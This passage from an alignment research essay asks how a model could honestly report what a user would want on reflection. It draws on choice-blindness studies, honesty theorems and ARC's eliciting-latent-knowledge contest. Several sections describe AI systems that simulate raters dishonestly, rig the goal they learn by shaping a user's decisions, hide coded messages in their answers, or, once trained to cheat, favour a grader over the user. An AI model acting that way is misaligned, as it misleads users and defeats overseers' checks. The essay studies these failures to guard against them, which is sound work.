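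Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that honesty gives the best expected score as long as the report has no effect on the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* establishes the result in its title for AI systems that affect outcomes by answering questions. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson look at a way around this. Roughly, the training procedure adjusts the model as if the outcome were fixed, even though a different report would have led to a different outcome. This removes the incentive to make Nadia more predictable. It doesn't help us choose between 0, 0.5 and 1 for the Nadia who exaggerates, since all three are fixed points.

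Much of the field still aims for stability. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes finding a stable point as the first algorithmic goal and covers refinements such as a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much between rounds. It also warns that such methods may favour models under which the data vary less. When people ask about their own lives, these methods could therefore favour advice that makes them more alike.

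### Swapped photographs

All of this matters only if reports about what people want change what they want. The best evidence that they do comes from research on *choice blindness*, in which experimenters give people false information about their own choices.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. The figure was no higher than 26 per cent even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something.

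The people who didn't notice explained choices they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those people gave for their real choices. A few explanations fit the original face, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn, so the first choice still had some influence on what people said.

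That experiment showed that people often accept a false report of what they chose, but it didn't test whether they came to like the face they had turned down. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested this by showing 40 people the same pairs later in the session and asking them to choose again.

| What happened the first time | Chose the same face again |
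|---|---|
| They received the face they had chosen | 93.3% |
| They received the other face (all swaps) | 56.6% |
| They received the other face and noticed | 82.5% |
| They received the other face and didn't notice | 43.8% |

The second row is the most informative because the drop from 93 to 57 per cent includes everyone, whether or not they noticed a swap. Comparing people who missed a swap with people who noticed could mislead, since those who missed it may have had weaker preferences to begin with. The experimenters randomly chose which pairs to swap, so the two figures should have been about the same if hearing about one's own choice had no effect.

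A second experiment tested whether people had simply grown fond of a face they had looked at for longer. In it, 20 people looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it. They kept to their original choice in 78 per cent of these cases, against about 62 per cent for another 20 people who had been given the wrong face by trickery. The groups are small and the difference is only just significant, but it suggests that believing you chose a face affects your later choice more than seeing it does.

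The effect on faces may not last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who rated every face for attractiveness later that day. When people had explained a choice while looking at the face they chose, they rated it 0.91 standard deviations above the other face. When they had explained a choice while looking at the wrong face, the gap was only 0.38. About two weeks later, 25 of them rated the faces again, and the two gaps were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

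Taya and colleagues also found that the number of people who "notice" depends on when you ask. During the task, participants remarked on only 17 per cent of the swaps, and 12 of the 32 people remarked on any. Another 12 mentioned a problem of this kind when asked about the task afterwards, bringing the total to 75 per cent. Once they heard that one group had seen swapped faces, 81 per cent said they had been in that group. Some of those who spoke up late were probably guessing, but others may have noticed and kept quiet.

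### Opinions a week later

People haven't spent much time thinking about which of two strangers looks nicer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used political opinions instead in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with twelve proposals, such as that the Swedish state should take schools back from local councils. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them on a tablet, which had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out their position, and the other half also had to give reasons for it. Everyone could change an answer at any time.

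People corrected 48 per cent of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

| What happened to the answer | On the opposite side minutes later | On the opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

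Here too, people who accepted an alteration had been less confident of their answers than people who corrected it, so the fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, corrected or not. On average, these moved about 13 points further towards the false side than the unaltered answers did, and about 5 of those points remained after a week. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the findings.

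Giving reasons made the change larger. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had argued for it moved about 10 points further in the next few minutes than those who had only read it out. This is worrying for Nadia, because she would explain to her friends why she had always really wanted to live abroad, and explaining it could make her want it more.

In the terms used above, the tablet displayed a false *x* and, for most of the answers that people accepted, *p*(*x*) soon ended up on the same side as *x*. The tablet was still wrong about their original answers, but it had become right about what they now thought. For many of them, it was no longer right a week later. A fixed point can therefore be temporary, so someone who wants a true report of Nadia's wish also has to decide how long the report must stay true.

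One reason for caution is that these people believed they were looking at their own choices and answers, whereas Nadia would know that the report came from a machine. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which participants thought they were choosing between options that flashed up too briefly to see, although no options appeared. When they learned what they had supposedly chosen, they liked it more than before, but only if they believed that they, rather than a computer, had made the choice. The sentence "you would want the job" may therefore have less effect on Nadia than "you told me in March that you wanted the job", which she could easily mistake for a memory. On the other hand, the report is presented as a description of what *she* would decide, and if she accepts that, she may come to think of the decision as hers.

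### Swapped chatbot answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) applied the method to people who rate AI answers. In an online study, 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the answer they had *not* picked, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants didn't notice the swap in 182 of the 200 cases (91 per cent).

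One participant had picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the rival answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

The justifications don't support the conclusion that raters have no real preferences, or that one can give them new ones at will. Only 42 of the 200 drew on the content of the swapped answer. Another 69 fitted the answer that the person had originally picked, so in more than a third of the cases people defended their real choice while looking at the wrong text. Of the rest, 71 were too vague to fit either answer ("Good response. I like it"), and in 18 the person pointed out the swap. Language models did this sorting, and Wu checked the results. About 40 per cent of the participants showed some awareness of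 the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu writes that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but he relies on the earlier studies for this. He never asked anybody to compare the same two answers again, and he lists such a retest as future work. Somebody could miss a swap without her wish having changed, because she had forgotten which text she picked, had suspected a fault in the website and carried on, or had never cared. His participants agreed with the dataset's existing ratings only 56 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50, so in many of the pairs they probably cared little about the difference between the answers. The swap also came after they had chosen, by which time an ordinary rating site would already have stored the correct choice. Most such sites don't ask for a justification.

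Replacing human raters with language models doesn't obviously help. Wu told fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but they could still see their earlier reasoning. When Wu had the models first give only their choice, without reasoning, one model's acceptance of the false reports rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent, so some of the apparent self-knowledge had come from rereading.

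Choosing between two chatbot answers is very different from deciding whether to leave an elderly father. Nobody has tested how such wishes hold up by telling people at random that they would or wouldn't want to emigrate and then following them for five years, and it would be wrong to do so. The closest evidence comes from Strandberg and colleagues, whose participants were most likely to correct an altered answer when their original opinion had been both extreme and confident. This suggests that Nadia would reject a report that she'd be glad to have the recruiter call her father. She asked the model about the job because she was less sure what she wanted, so a false report about it would be more likely to come true.

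## What training on judges' feedback can teach in each case

In the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator both earn a perfect score in training. Friedl and colleagues formalized this observation in theorems. Their assumptions are natural when the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, but some of them fail when the question is what a person would want on reflection.

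### The missing arrow

Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables are facts about the world, some are an agent's decisions, and some are scores that training pushes the agent to raise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides.

In their main example, an AI reads a weather report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Someone asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they can't make the score depend on it. The main path through the diagram is

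sunshine → measurements → answer → score.

Another path runs from the measurements to the score through the developers' verdict, because the developers use the measurements to check answers. But no arrow runs directly from sunshine to the score. In the vault case, the diamond's location replaces sunshine and the footage replaces the measurements.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it can see. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken call is honest if he trusts the linesman, but he isn't truthful. If an agent is capable enough and its evidence settles the question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding truthful answers looks like a good way to get honest ones.

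Training on judges' feedback may not make an agent honest, partly because judges can make mistakes that the agent can predict. Under certain conditions, every agent that does as well as possible in training will be dishonest, because it scores higher by matching the judges' verdicts than by giving its own best guess. Random mistakes are less harmful. If a judge hits the wrong key one time in twenty, with no pattern, the true answer is still the best prediction of what the judge will enter.

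The second reason, their impossibility theorem, applies even if the feedback contains no mistakes. Suppose the evaluators are always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and the training strategy doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. Then the strategy may produce a simulator of the evaluators instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares a goal that gives a point for stating the most probable value of the hidden variable with one that gives a point for matching the evaluator. In training, the evaluator's verdict is always the most probable value, so both goals reward the same behaviour. An agent with the second goal will pass every test and will later repeat the evaluator's mistakes.

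The theorem doesn't imply that honest agents are unlikely. It also doesn't rule out methods that aren't indifferent, for example because they penalise complicated reporters or examine what happens inside the network.

### Redrawing the diagram for a wish

Friedl and colleagues don't discuss wishes, so the rest of this comparison is an extension of their diagram and not one of their results.

If we simply put Nadia's wish where the sunshine was, we get a loop. Her wish influences her letters, the letters inform the report, and the report influences her wish. Causal influence diagrams don't allow loops, so we have to distinguish what she wants before she hears the report from what she wants at the end of the month:

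earlier wish → letters → report → later wish.

Another arrow runs directly from the earlier wish to the later one. Nadia's question is about the later wish, which changes how well the theorems' assumptions hold.

| Assumption | The diamond | Nadia's later wish |
|---|---|---|
| The question picks out one variable | Holds | Holds only once someone has fixed a reflection procedure |
| The answer doesn't affect that variable | Holds | Fails if she hears the answer and it influences her |
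| The answer affects the score only directly | Holds | Holds for instant ratings, fails for her own later verdict |
| It is clear what counts as an evaluator's mistake | Holds | Holds only once someone has chosen the right judge |

The second row affects how we define honesty. The AI's answer doesn't change the probability that the sun was shining, so we can ask for the most probable value without mentioning the answer. But the probability that Nadia will want the job may depend on what she hears. We would have to ask which value is most probable given her letters *and* given that she hears that value reported, so we are back to looking for fixed points. There would then be several honest reports for some versions of Nadia and none for the contrarian.

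The theorem about predictable mistakes and the finding that honest and truthful answers coincide for capable agents both require the condition in the third row. If a rater scores the report right after reading it, Nadia's later wish has no effect on the score, so the condition holds. But training on that score doesn't reward the model for working out her later wish. If the developers instead ask Nadia at the end of the month, the report affects her wish, which affects her verdict, which sets the score. The condition then fails, so we can't apply either result as it stands.

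The impossibility theorem holds without this condition, but only if the two goals require different reports in at least one case. Suppose Nadia comes to want whatever the report says she wants. A reporter that repeats the rater's opinion will then always be right about her later wish and score perfectly on both goals. The theorem doesn't apply to this case, but only because the report caused the wish it described.

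We might also want an arrow from a judge's acceptance to the wish. Arrows stand for causes, so one is fine if Nadia wants the job more because she has told her friends she is going. But if her verdict after reflection is part of what *makes it true* that she wants the job, we would have to merge the verdict and the wish into one variable instead, and this judge could then never be mistaken.

A hired rater might agree with the reflective Nadia in every training case and disagree with her in a harder one. So once we have settled that Nadia after a particular month of reflection is the right judge, the theorem applies much as it does to the diamond, with her verdict as the hidden variable. Training on raters' feedback can't guarantee a reporter that gives her verdict instead of theirs.

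### Goals that the learner can influence

A model that keeps learning what Nadia wants while it helps her has a further problem, because its own actions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for agents that learn a goal while pursuing it.

They define two properties that such learning might have. Let *R* be a possible goal, *μ* a possible state of the world (including how people in it would respond to questions), and *h* everything the agent has done and seen. The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule *η*, which assigns probabilities to goals in each possible world, such that

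P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *η*, *μ*) · P(*μ* | *h*),

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. The agent's experience then matters only as evidence about which world it is in, and the world settles the goal.

The process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour doesn't change the goal it should expect to learn on average. An agent may still influence an unriggable process, but it can't push the average towards a goal it finds easier.

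Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Whether the child can influence the result depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal chance | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
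| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In some of the worlds that row covers, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the world alone doesn't determine which career is the right goal. That also depends on which parent the child asks. However, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goals if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

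Suppose banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1. In the bottom row, a child who wants points will ask the mother. Now suppose the child loses a point for asking her, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her and gets 9 points instead of 1. Yet asking the father would have been one point better both for a future banker and for a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of its goals would produce this kind of waste.

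An agent may also avoid learning. In a small simulated grid, one agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if it asked them. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it valued the banker's money at half of 10 points, less 0.1 for the step to reach it, or 4.9. Asking would have left it with less than 1 point, so it took the money without asking. Under the goal it knew it would have learned, this earned −0.1.

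An assistant could treat Nadia in the same way. Suppose it arranges the four conversations and will then help her with whatever she says she wants at the end of the month. It earns 10 points for helping her move and 1 point for helping her build a life around her father's care. She decides to stay if she hears from the doctor first and to go otherwise, so the assistant can earn 10 points by scheduling the doctor second. Everyone still tells her the truth, and the assistant still does exactly what she asks.

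Suppose instead that someone draws the order by lot before the assistant does anything, and the assistant has no other influence on Nadia. The chance that she decides to go is 75 per cent whatever the assistant does, so its expected score is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75. This learning process is uninfluenceable, because the lot and Nadia's reactions are facts the assistant can discover but not change.

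Being unriggable would not be enough to protect her. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose colour is decided by a coin toss, and which earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50 per cent either way, but it can expect more points if it swaps, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Similarly, an assistant with a thousand users could change which of them want to emigrate without changing how many do.

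They suggest a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. We could give a new agent one of three instructions. If we tell it to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If we tell it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the goal itself. But if we tell it to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope if we had never switched it on, a note it writes is no evidence of what that goal would have been, so it again can't influence the goal.

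For Nadia, the third instruction would mean using the wish she would have reached if the model had never advised her as the training target. The report can't change that target, but somebody still has to choose it. In the grid experiment, the agent walked to the mother by default, so her answer counted as correct and the father's didn't. Similarly, choosing an unadvised month that starts with the doctor makes "stay" correct. Without advice, Nadia might also have misread the tax rules, one of the things she wanted the model's help with.

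Uninfluenceable learning requires a rule, *η*, for how facts about the world determine the goal. Those facts don't have to be independent of every judge. How Nadia would respond to a given month is a fact about the world, even if her response helps to constitute her wish. The rule is trivial for the diamond, but for Nadia it has to include a reflection procedure, and the mathematics works equally well with any such procedure.

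Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so its designers have to settle a great deal in advance. This is a practical problem for wishes, because people often discover what they care about only when they see what someone has done for them.

### Easy cases and correct labels

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to the factual problem. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Prizes went to proposals that overcame the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, but ARC also described further counterexamples to the main families of prize-winning ideas. So none of these remedies is known to work even for the diamond, and some fail in new ways when applied to wishes.

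The simplest hope is that a reporter will learn from easy cases and generalise correctly to hard ones. For the diamond, the hard cases have the same kind of answer as the easy ones, and are hard only because people can't see it. For wishes, cases like the furious letter are easy because every sensible way of thinking gives the same answer.

These cases therefore can't teach a model which procedure to use when the procedures disagree. We could build 24 reporters, each predicting what a person would decide after hearing from the relevant people in a different order. All 24 would get the letter right, as would the approval predictor. Even if training could exclude the approval predictor, feedback on these cases wouldn't distinguish between the 24 reporters.

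Better labels have a similar limit. Suppose Nadia's training example has the label "yes". It is correct if the judge is the rater or the excited Nadia of today. It is also correct if the judge is Nadia after a month that starts with the accountant, and it is an error if the month starts with the doctor. A developer who wants to remove errors from the data has to choose a judge before counting them. (It would also help if the labels reflected what raters thought, and Wu's participants often failed to notice a swapped answer.)

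Christiano and colleagues propose a more forgiving way to score the reporter. For each answer *A*, the developers generate an alternative *A*′, and the reporter loses a point only if a human is confident that *A* is unambiguously worse than *A*′. This rule works well for Nadia's factual mistakes. If the hospital abroad is about to close, "yes" is clearly worse than "no", provided that someone has told the rater about the closure. But when the answer depends only on the order of her conversations, neither answer is unambiguously worse. The reporter then loses no points either way, so it isn't taught a false answer, but it learns nothing about these cases.

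They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human's judgment could be wrong. The critic would be useful if it told the rater that Nadia had misread the shift pattern. It is less clear how it should handle considerations she already knows but might weigh differently. If it mentions Nadia's father before her career, it may affect the rater the way the doctor's early call affected Nadia.

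### Better-informed raters

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make labels more accurate. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to fool other people, then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who only thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, but the operator's label will be correct. However, the reporter could learn to simulate a human who checks all hundred weaknesses, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

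They then suppose that AI assistants help people learn new science. This would improve the labels further, but explaining everything to people might take far more computation than training the predictor. In that case, the predictor could always be ahead of people's understanding.

This obstacle may be less serious for wishes. Nadia's decision probably doesn't depend on physics that nobody can explain to her. Better information about the hospital and her letters would correct many of a rater's mistakes. But a well-informed stranger might know exactly how much she dreads leaving and still give that dread a different weight than she would.

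One group of proposals in the Alignment Research Center's contest comes closer to what predicting a wish requires. These proposals involve a series of judges, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on, each of whom has had more time to investigate than the last. A model learns to predict the early judges, in the hope that it will generalise to the truth, or at least to a judge much later in the series than any in the training data. ARC objects that the model might learn to simulate some slightly better judge, *H*(*M*), who still misses certain kinds of tampering.

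For Nadia, a suitable *H*(*M*) might be exactly what we want. If *H*(1) is Nadia after a day's thought and *H*(30) is Nadia after a month's, then simulating *H*(30) is enough to predict what she would want after that month. But these proposals also assume that the series eventually converges on correct judgments, and Nadia's judgments may settle without being correct. After a month that started with the doctor, another year of thought could just make her surer that she should stay, whereas if she had started with the accountant, it could make her surer that she should go.

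There is also a technical problem with labeling each training example with *n*, the judge's place in the series, and then asking the model about a very large *n*. ARC expects the model to consider how such a label could have come about. If no real judge could have thought for that long, the most likely explanation might be a mistake in the data. So if the model is asked what Nadia would want after a thousand years of reflection, it might instead predict what would appear in the data because of a typing error.

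### Consistency checks

A human simulator considers each case separately, so its answers might not fit together. One proposal in the contest is to require reporters to be continuous. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. Raising it takes one second in the first attempt, half a second in the next, then a quarter, and so on. In the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts and no theft in the tenth.

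We could try to penalise that jump. The Alignment Research Center objects that small changes inside a predictor may stand for large changes in the world, for example if it stores its beliefs as sentences and adds "not" to one. The direct translator would then have to jump too.

When a reporter predicts people's wishes, a jump in its predictions may reflect a real jump in what the person would want. Moving the doctor's call from the first week to the second changes Nadia's decision from "stay" to "go". Penalising jumps would therefore favour an approval predictor that encourages every excited user over a reporter that correctly predicts both decisions.

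Other checks apply in both cases. A reporter shouldn't change its answer because someone rewords the question. If it predicts "stay" for the six orders that begin with the doctor and "go" for the other eighteen, it shouldn't also report that she would want to go whatever order she followed. These checks can expose an approval predictor whose answers conflict, but a more sophisticated one could learn to keep its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues raise the same worry about the vault, and doubt that consistency alone could ever be enough to determine the truth.

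The largest group of prize-winners suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help another AI to do something, such as work out the predictor's internal state. Flattery would do little to help with this, so the idea could help with reporting Nadia's present wishes. If the reporter reveals that she dreads leaving, another AI can predict her letters better. But the reporter could also use its answers as a code, passing on useful numbers through its choice of words or its answers to questions that no observation can settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

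What verdict Nadia would reach after a month that never happens is another such question. If "yes" and "no" fit all the evidence equally well, the reporter can choose between them to send any message to the other AI. Rewarding the reporter for useful answers would then give it a reason to misuse the answer Nadia asked for in this way.

### Penalties on complexity and computing time

Since the human simulator and the direct translator can behave identically in training, Christiano and colleagues also look for differences in how they work. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans reason, while the translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor's model of the world, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator.

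This idea is weak because translation can become harder without limit. If the predictor describes the vault in terms of atoms, and later in terms of fields, finding the diamond in that description takes more and more work. The human simulator stays the same size because human reasoning hasn't changed, so for a large enough predictor it becomes simpler than the translator.

When the question is about a wish, a translator must model how Nadia would reason, whatever the predictor is like, so it can't gain an advantage by not modeling a person. This changes the comparison, which is roughly as follows.

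| | What the pleasing reporter needs | What the direct translator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | A model of the labeller | A way to find the diamond in the predictor |
| Nadia's wish on reflection | A model of the rater | A way to find Nadia's attitudes in the predictor, a model of how she deliberates, and a reflection procedure |

The predictor may supply some of this. A model that has learned to predict two years of Nadia's letters must have learned a lot about how she thinks, and a reporter that shares its computations wouldn't have to relearn it. But a predictor trained on many people's writing has probably also learned how a typical rater thinks. A complexity penalty could still favour the translator if Nadia's attitudes were easy to find and the rater's tastes were unusually complicated, but there is no general reason to expect this.

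A penalty on computing time looks worse, since in Nadia's case it would normally favour the approval predictor. In the vault, the translator might save time because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, whereas the simulator has to compute a human's conclusions from scratch. For Nadia, the predictor has probably not computed how her month would end, since that wouldn't help it predict this week's letters. The translator would therefore have to simulate four conversations and the weeks of thought between them, while the approval predictor only has to simulate someone reading a message for a few minutes.

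Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. If a robber steals the diamond early in the video, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator may have to wait until the end, in case the robber's screen rips and a human notices. The order is reversed for Nadia's question, because the rater's reaction depends on the message she has already sent, while her considered verdict comes a month later.

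Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed detecting human simulators by checking whether a reporter contains something that would help predict human behaviour. ARC's counterexample is a simulator whose workings are too scrambled to recognise. When the task is to predict wishes, the check would fail even without scrambling, because a translator that predicts Nadia's verdict should also be good at predicting human behaviour. We would need to tell a model of Nadia from a model of the rater, and the two are likely to have much in common.

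### Labels from later judgment

If a labeller isn't sure whether the diamond is in the vault, the best remedy is to open the vault and look. If the labeller isn't sure what someone would want on reflection, the nearest equivalent is to wait and ask that person later. For example, someone who has flown to the wrong city can judge the booking much better than a rater who liked the low fare.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, 2025) simulates them. In ordinary training on human feedback, evaluators score an answer based on their immediate reaction. In RLHS, they see a simulated account of what happened after someone received the answer before scoring it. The researchers tested the method on three tasks in which an AI acts as a consultant, and also ran experiments with people. The advice served users significantly better than it did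 after training on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. There was some evidence that the benefit carried over from one task to another.

This is encouraging because it suggests that pleasing people and serving them conflict less when people can see the consequences. Part of the benefit should carry over to Nadia's case. If a simulation shows her arriving at a hospital that closes three weeks later, no rater will reward the model for telling her to go. But *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture situations that unfold in many stages over a long period, and emigrating is one of those. The rating may depend on whether the rater sees Nadia's miserable first winter or sees her five years later, glad that she went.

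Another problem with real hindsight is that the advice helps shape the person who later judges it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of people who emigrate say a year later that they were right to go, and 70 per cent of people who stay say they were right to stay, regardless of what they wanted beforehand. Suppose too that everyone follows the model's advice. A model that learns to maximise later approval will then advise everyone to emigrate, without needing any information about Nadia. Armstrong and colleagues would call this process riggable.

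Simulation could help, because a rater could see both lives before scoring the advice, whereas the real Nadia can live only one of them. But the label would be only as accurate as the simulation, including its account of how she would come to feel. If a model has learned to produce simulations that raters find convincing, the original problem recurs in the simulator. The Alignment Research Center makes this point about proposals to train reporters in simulated worlds. Better machine learning might make the simulations more realistic, but then someone would need to elicit the simulator's latent knowledge.

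A sealed forecast would avoid some of these difficulties. Suppose many people face decisions like Nadia's and agree to spend a month thinking. The researchers randomize the order of each person's conversations. The model predicts what each person will decide, and nobody sees the prediction until the month is over. The researchers then score it against the person's actual decision. The model can't improve its score by changing anyone's mind, and a rater's preference for enthusiasm doesn't affect the label.

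Such labels would be expensive, but they would be the closest thing to opening the vault. They would show only one order per person, so the model would have to infer from other people what Nadia would have decided after a different month. The people in the study would also not have heard their reports, whereas the real Nadia will hear hers. And the impossibility theorem would still apply to any mistakes in the verdicts. If everyone in the study judges their own wishes correctly, a model that has learned what people *say* after a month will score as well as one that has learned what they *want*, because the two would give different answers only about someone who deceives herself.

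## Candidate definitions of a direct translator for wishes

Before training a model to forecast Nadia's reflective preference, we have to define exactly what it should forecast. This is simple for the diamond, where a direct translator finds where the predictor places the diamond and answers accordingly. For a wish, there are at least six plausible definitions.

A good definition should give exactly one answer. That answer shouldn't depend on whether the model reports it, and it should be able to differ from what a rater would approve, since otherwise we could just train on approval. The diamond's location has all these properties. For Nadia, suppose as before that she decides to stay if she hears from the doctor first, which happens in six of the 24 orders, and to go otherwise. Suppose also that the rater likes enthusiasm and approves of "yes".

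### Reading a wish off the network

The most literal version of the direct translator would find the part of the model that represents what Nadia wants and read it out. A more ambitious version would cover human values in general. Developers would train a predictor so good at predicting people that it must contain a model of what people value. They would then extract that model, turn it into a score for outcomes, and give the score to another AI as its goal. This approach is attractive because predictions are easy to train. Developers can check them against what happened, whereas nobody has a list of correct values to check against.

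The plan assumes the predictor contains such a model. But people may mostly follow short-term habits and judge outcomes inconsistently, in which case a good predictor would represent the habits and the inconsistencies. Or working out people's values may require detailed knowledge of the brain, which a model doesn't need if it only predicts behaviour. Nadia's model probably represents her dread of leaving, but not what she would conclude after a month that never happens.

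Even if the right variable exists, labels are a weak guide to identifying it. Suppose the model's whole picture of a person consists of three switches, each on or off, which makes eight possible patterns. A dictionary for "would want to go" translates each pattern as "yes" or "no", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible dictionaries. If the training examples cover five patterns, the other three can still be translated either way, so 2³ = 8 dictionaries fit every label. If Nadia's pattern is one of those three, four of the eight dictionaries translate it as "yes" and four as "no".

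A dictionary can fit the training labels perfectly even when the labels are wrong. Suppose the raters wrote "yes" for everyone who sounded excited. As long as people with the same pattern always got the same label, there is some dictionary under which all those labels are true. A reporter that uses this dictionary reads its answers off the model's internal state, as a direct translator should, but gives the raters' answer on every training case.

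Real networks have thousands of numbers in place of three switches, so nearly every input leaves its own pattern. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about claims that a network implements a particular algorithm. To support such a claim, researchers look for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by running the network on one input, swapping in part of its internal state from another, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper shows that if the map can be as complicated as you like, you can map any network onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

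They also tried this on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The maps passed the swapping test 100 per cent of the time, although the models couldn't do the task.

Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but we have to assume that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough once a model had trained for longer, so a simple map that works is better evidence than a complicated one. But they see no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. For the diamond, we could at least check a candidate variable against thefts we staged ourselves. To check one for Nadia's reflective preference, we would need people who had finished reflecting, and for that we would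 need a reflection procedure.

It would help to know whether models represent what a person will approve of separately from what is good for that person. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly, but a few come close. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with users to please them, genuinely agreeing with them and praising them correspond to different directions in a network's internal state, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken each behavior without affecting the others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, to detect sycophancy about facts and about opinions. A probe for one kind worked nearly as well on the other in Google's Gemma, but much worse in Meta's Llama.

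This could help detect when an approval predictor gives an answer because it would please someone, but it doesn't locate a representation of the user's interests. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction that tracks how favourable something is to the character the model is playing, rather than to the user. The direction ranks harmful tasks below harmless ones when the model plays its usual helpful assistant, and the ranking flips when the model plays an evil character.

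The closest evidence on the conflict between rater and user comes from a behavioural experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) changed what models believed about a grader's preferences, for instance about coding style, and measured how their behaviour changed. When the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, training one model to cheat for reward widened the gap in the grader's favour from 29 to 83 percentage points. In another model, the gap rose only from 0 to 7 points.

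The user in that experiment has a preference that somebody can state. For Nadia, a researcher might look for internal differences between cases where people approved of an answer and stayed glad, and cases where they approved and later regretted it. But this would separate approval from regret, and regret is itself a judge's verdict at a particular time.

### One month or all of them

The model could instead report what Nadia would decide after one month that somebody has described in full, including whom she talks to, in what order and how much she sleeps. If she talks to the doctor first, the model reports, "After this month, you would decide to stay." This definition does well because there is exactly one answer, if the description leaves nothing important open. The answer doesn't depend on the report, provided that Nadia doesn't hear the report during the month, and it isn't the "yes"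 that the rater wanted.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) offers a procedure that people could follow. A language model leads each user through a dialogue about what they value, and developers use the results to guide an AI system. The paper's rationale is that preferences seldom exist ready-made, and that people form them in new situations by reflecting. If that is right, the part of Nadia's wish that she hasn't formed yet can't be read off the network, and a different dialogue might lead her to form a different preference.

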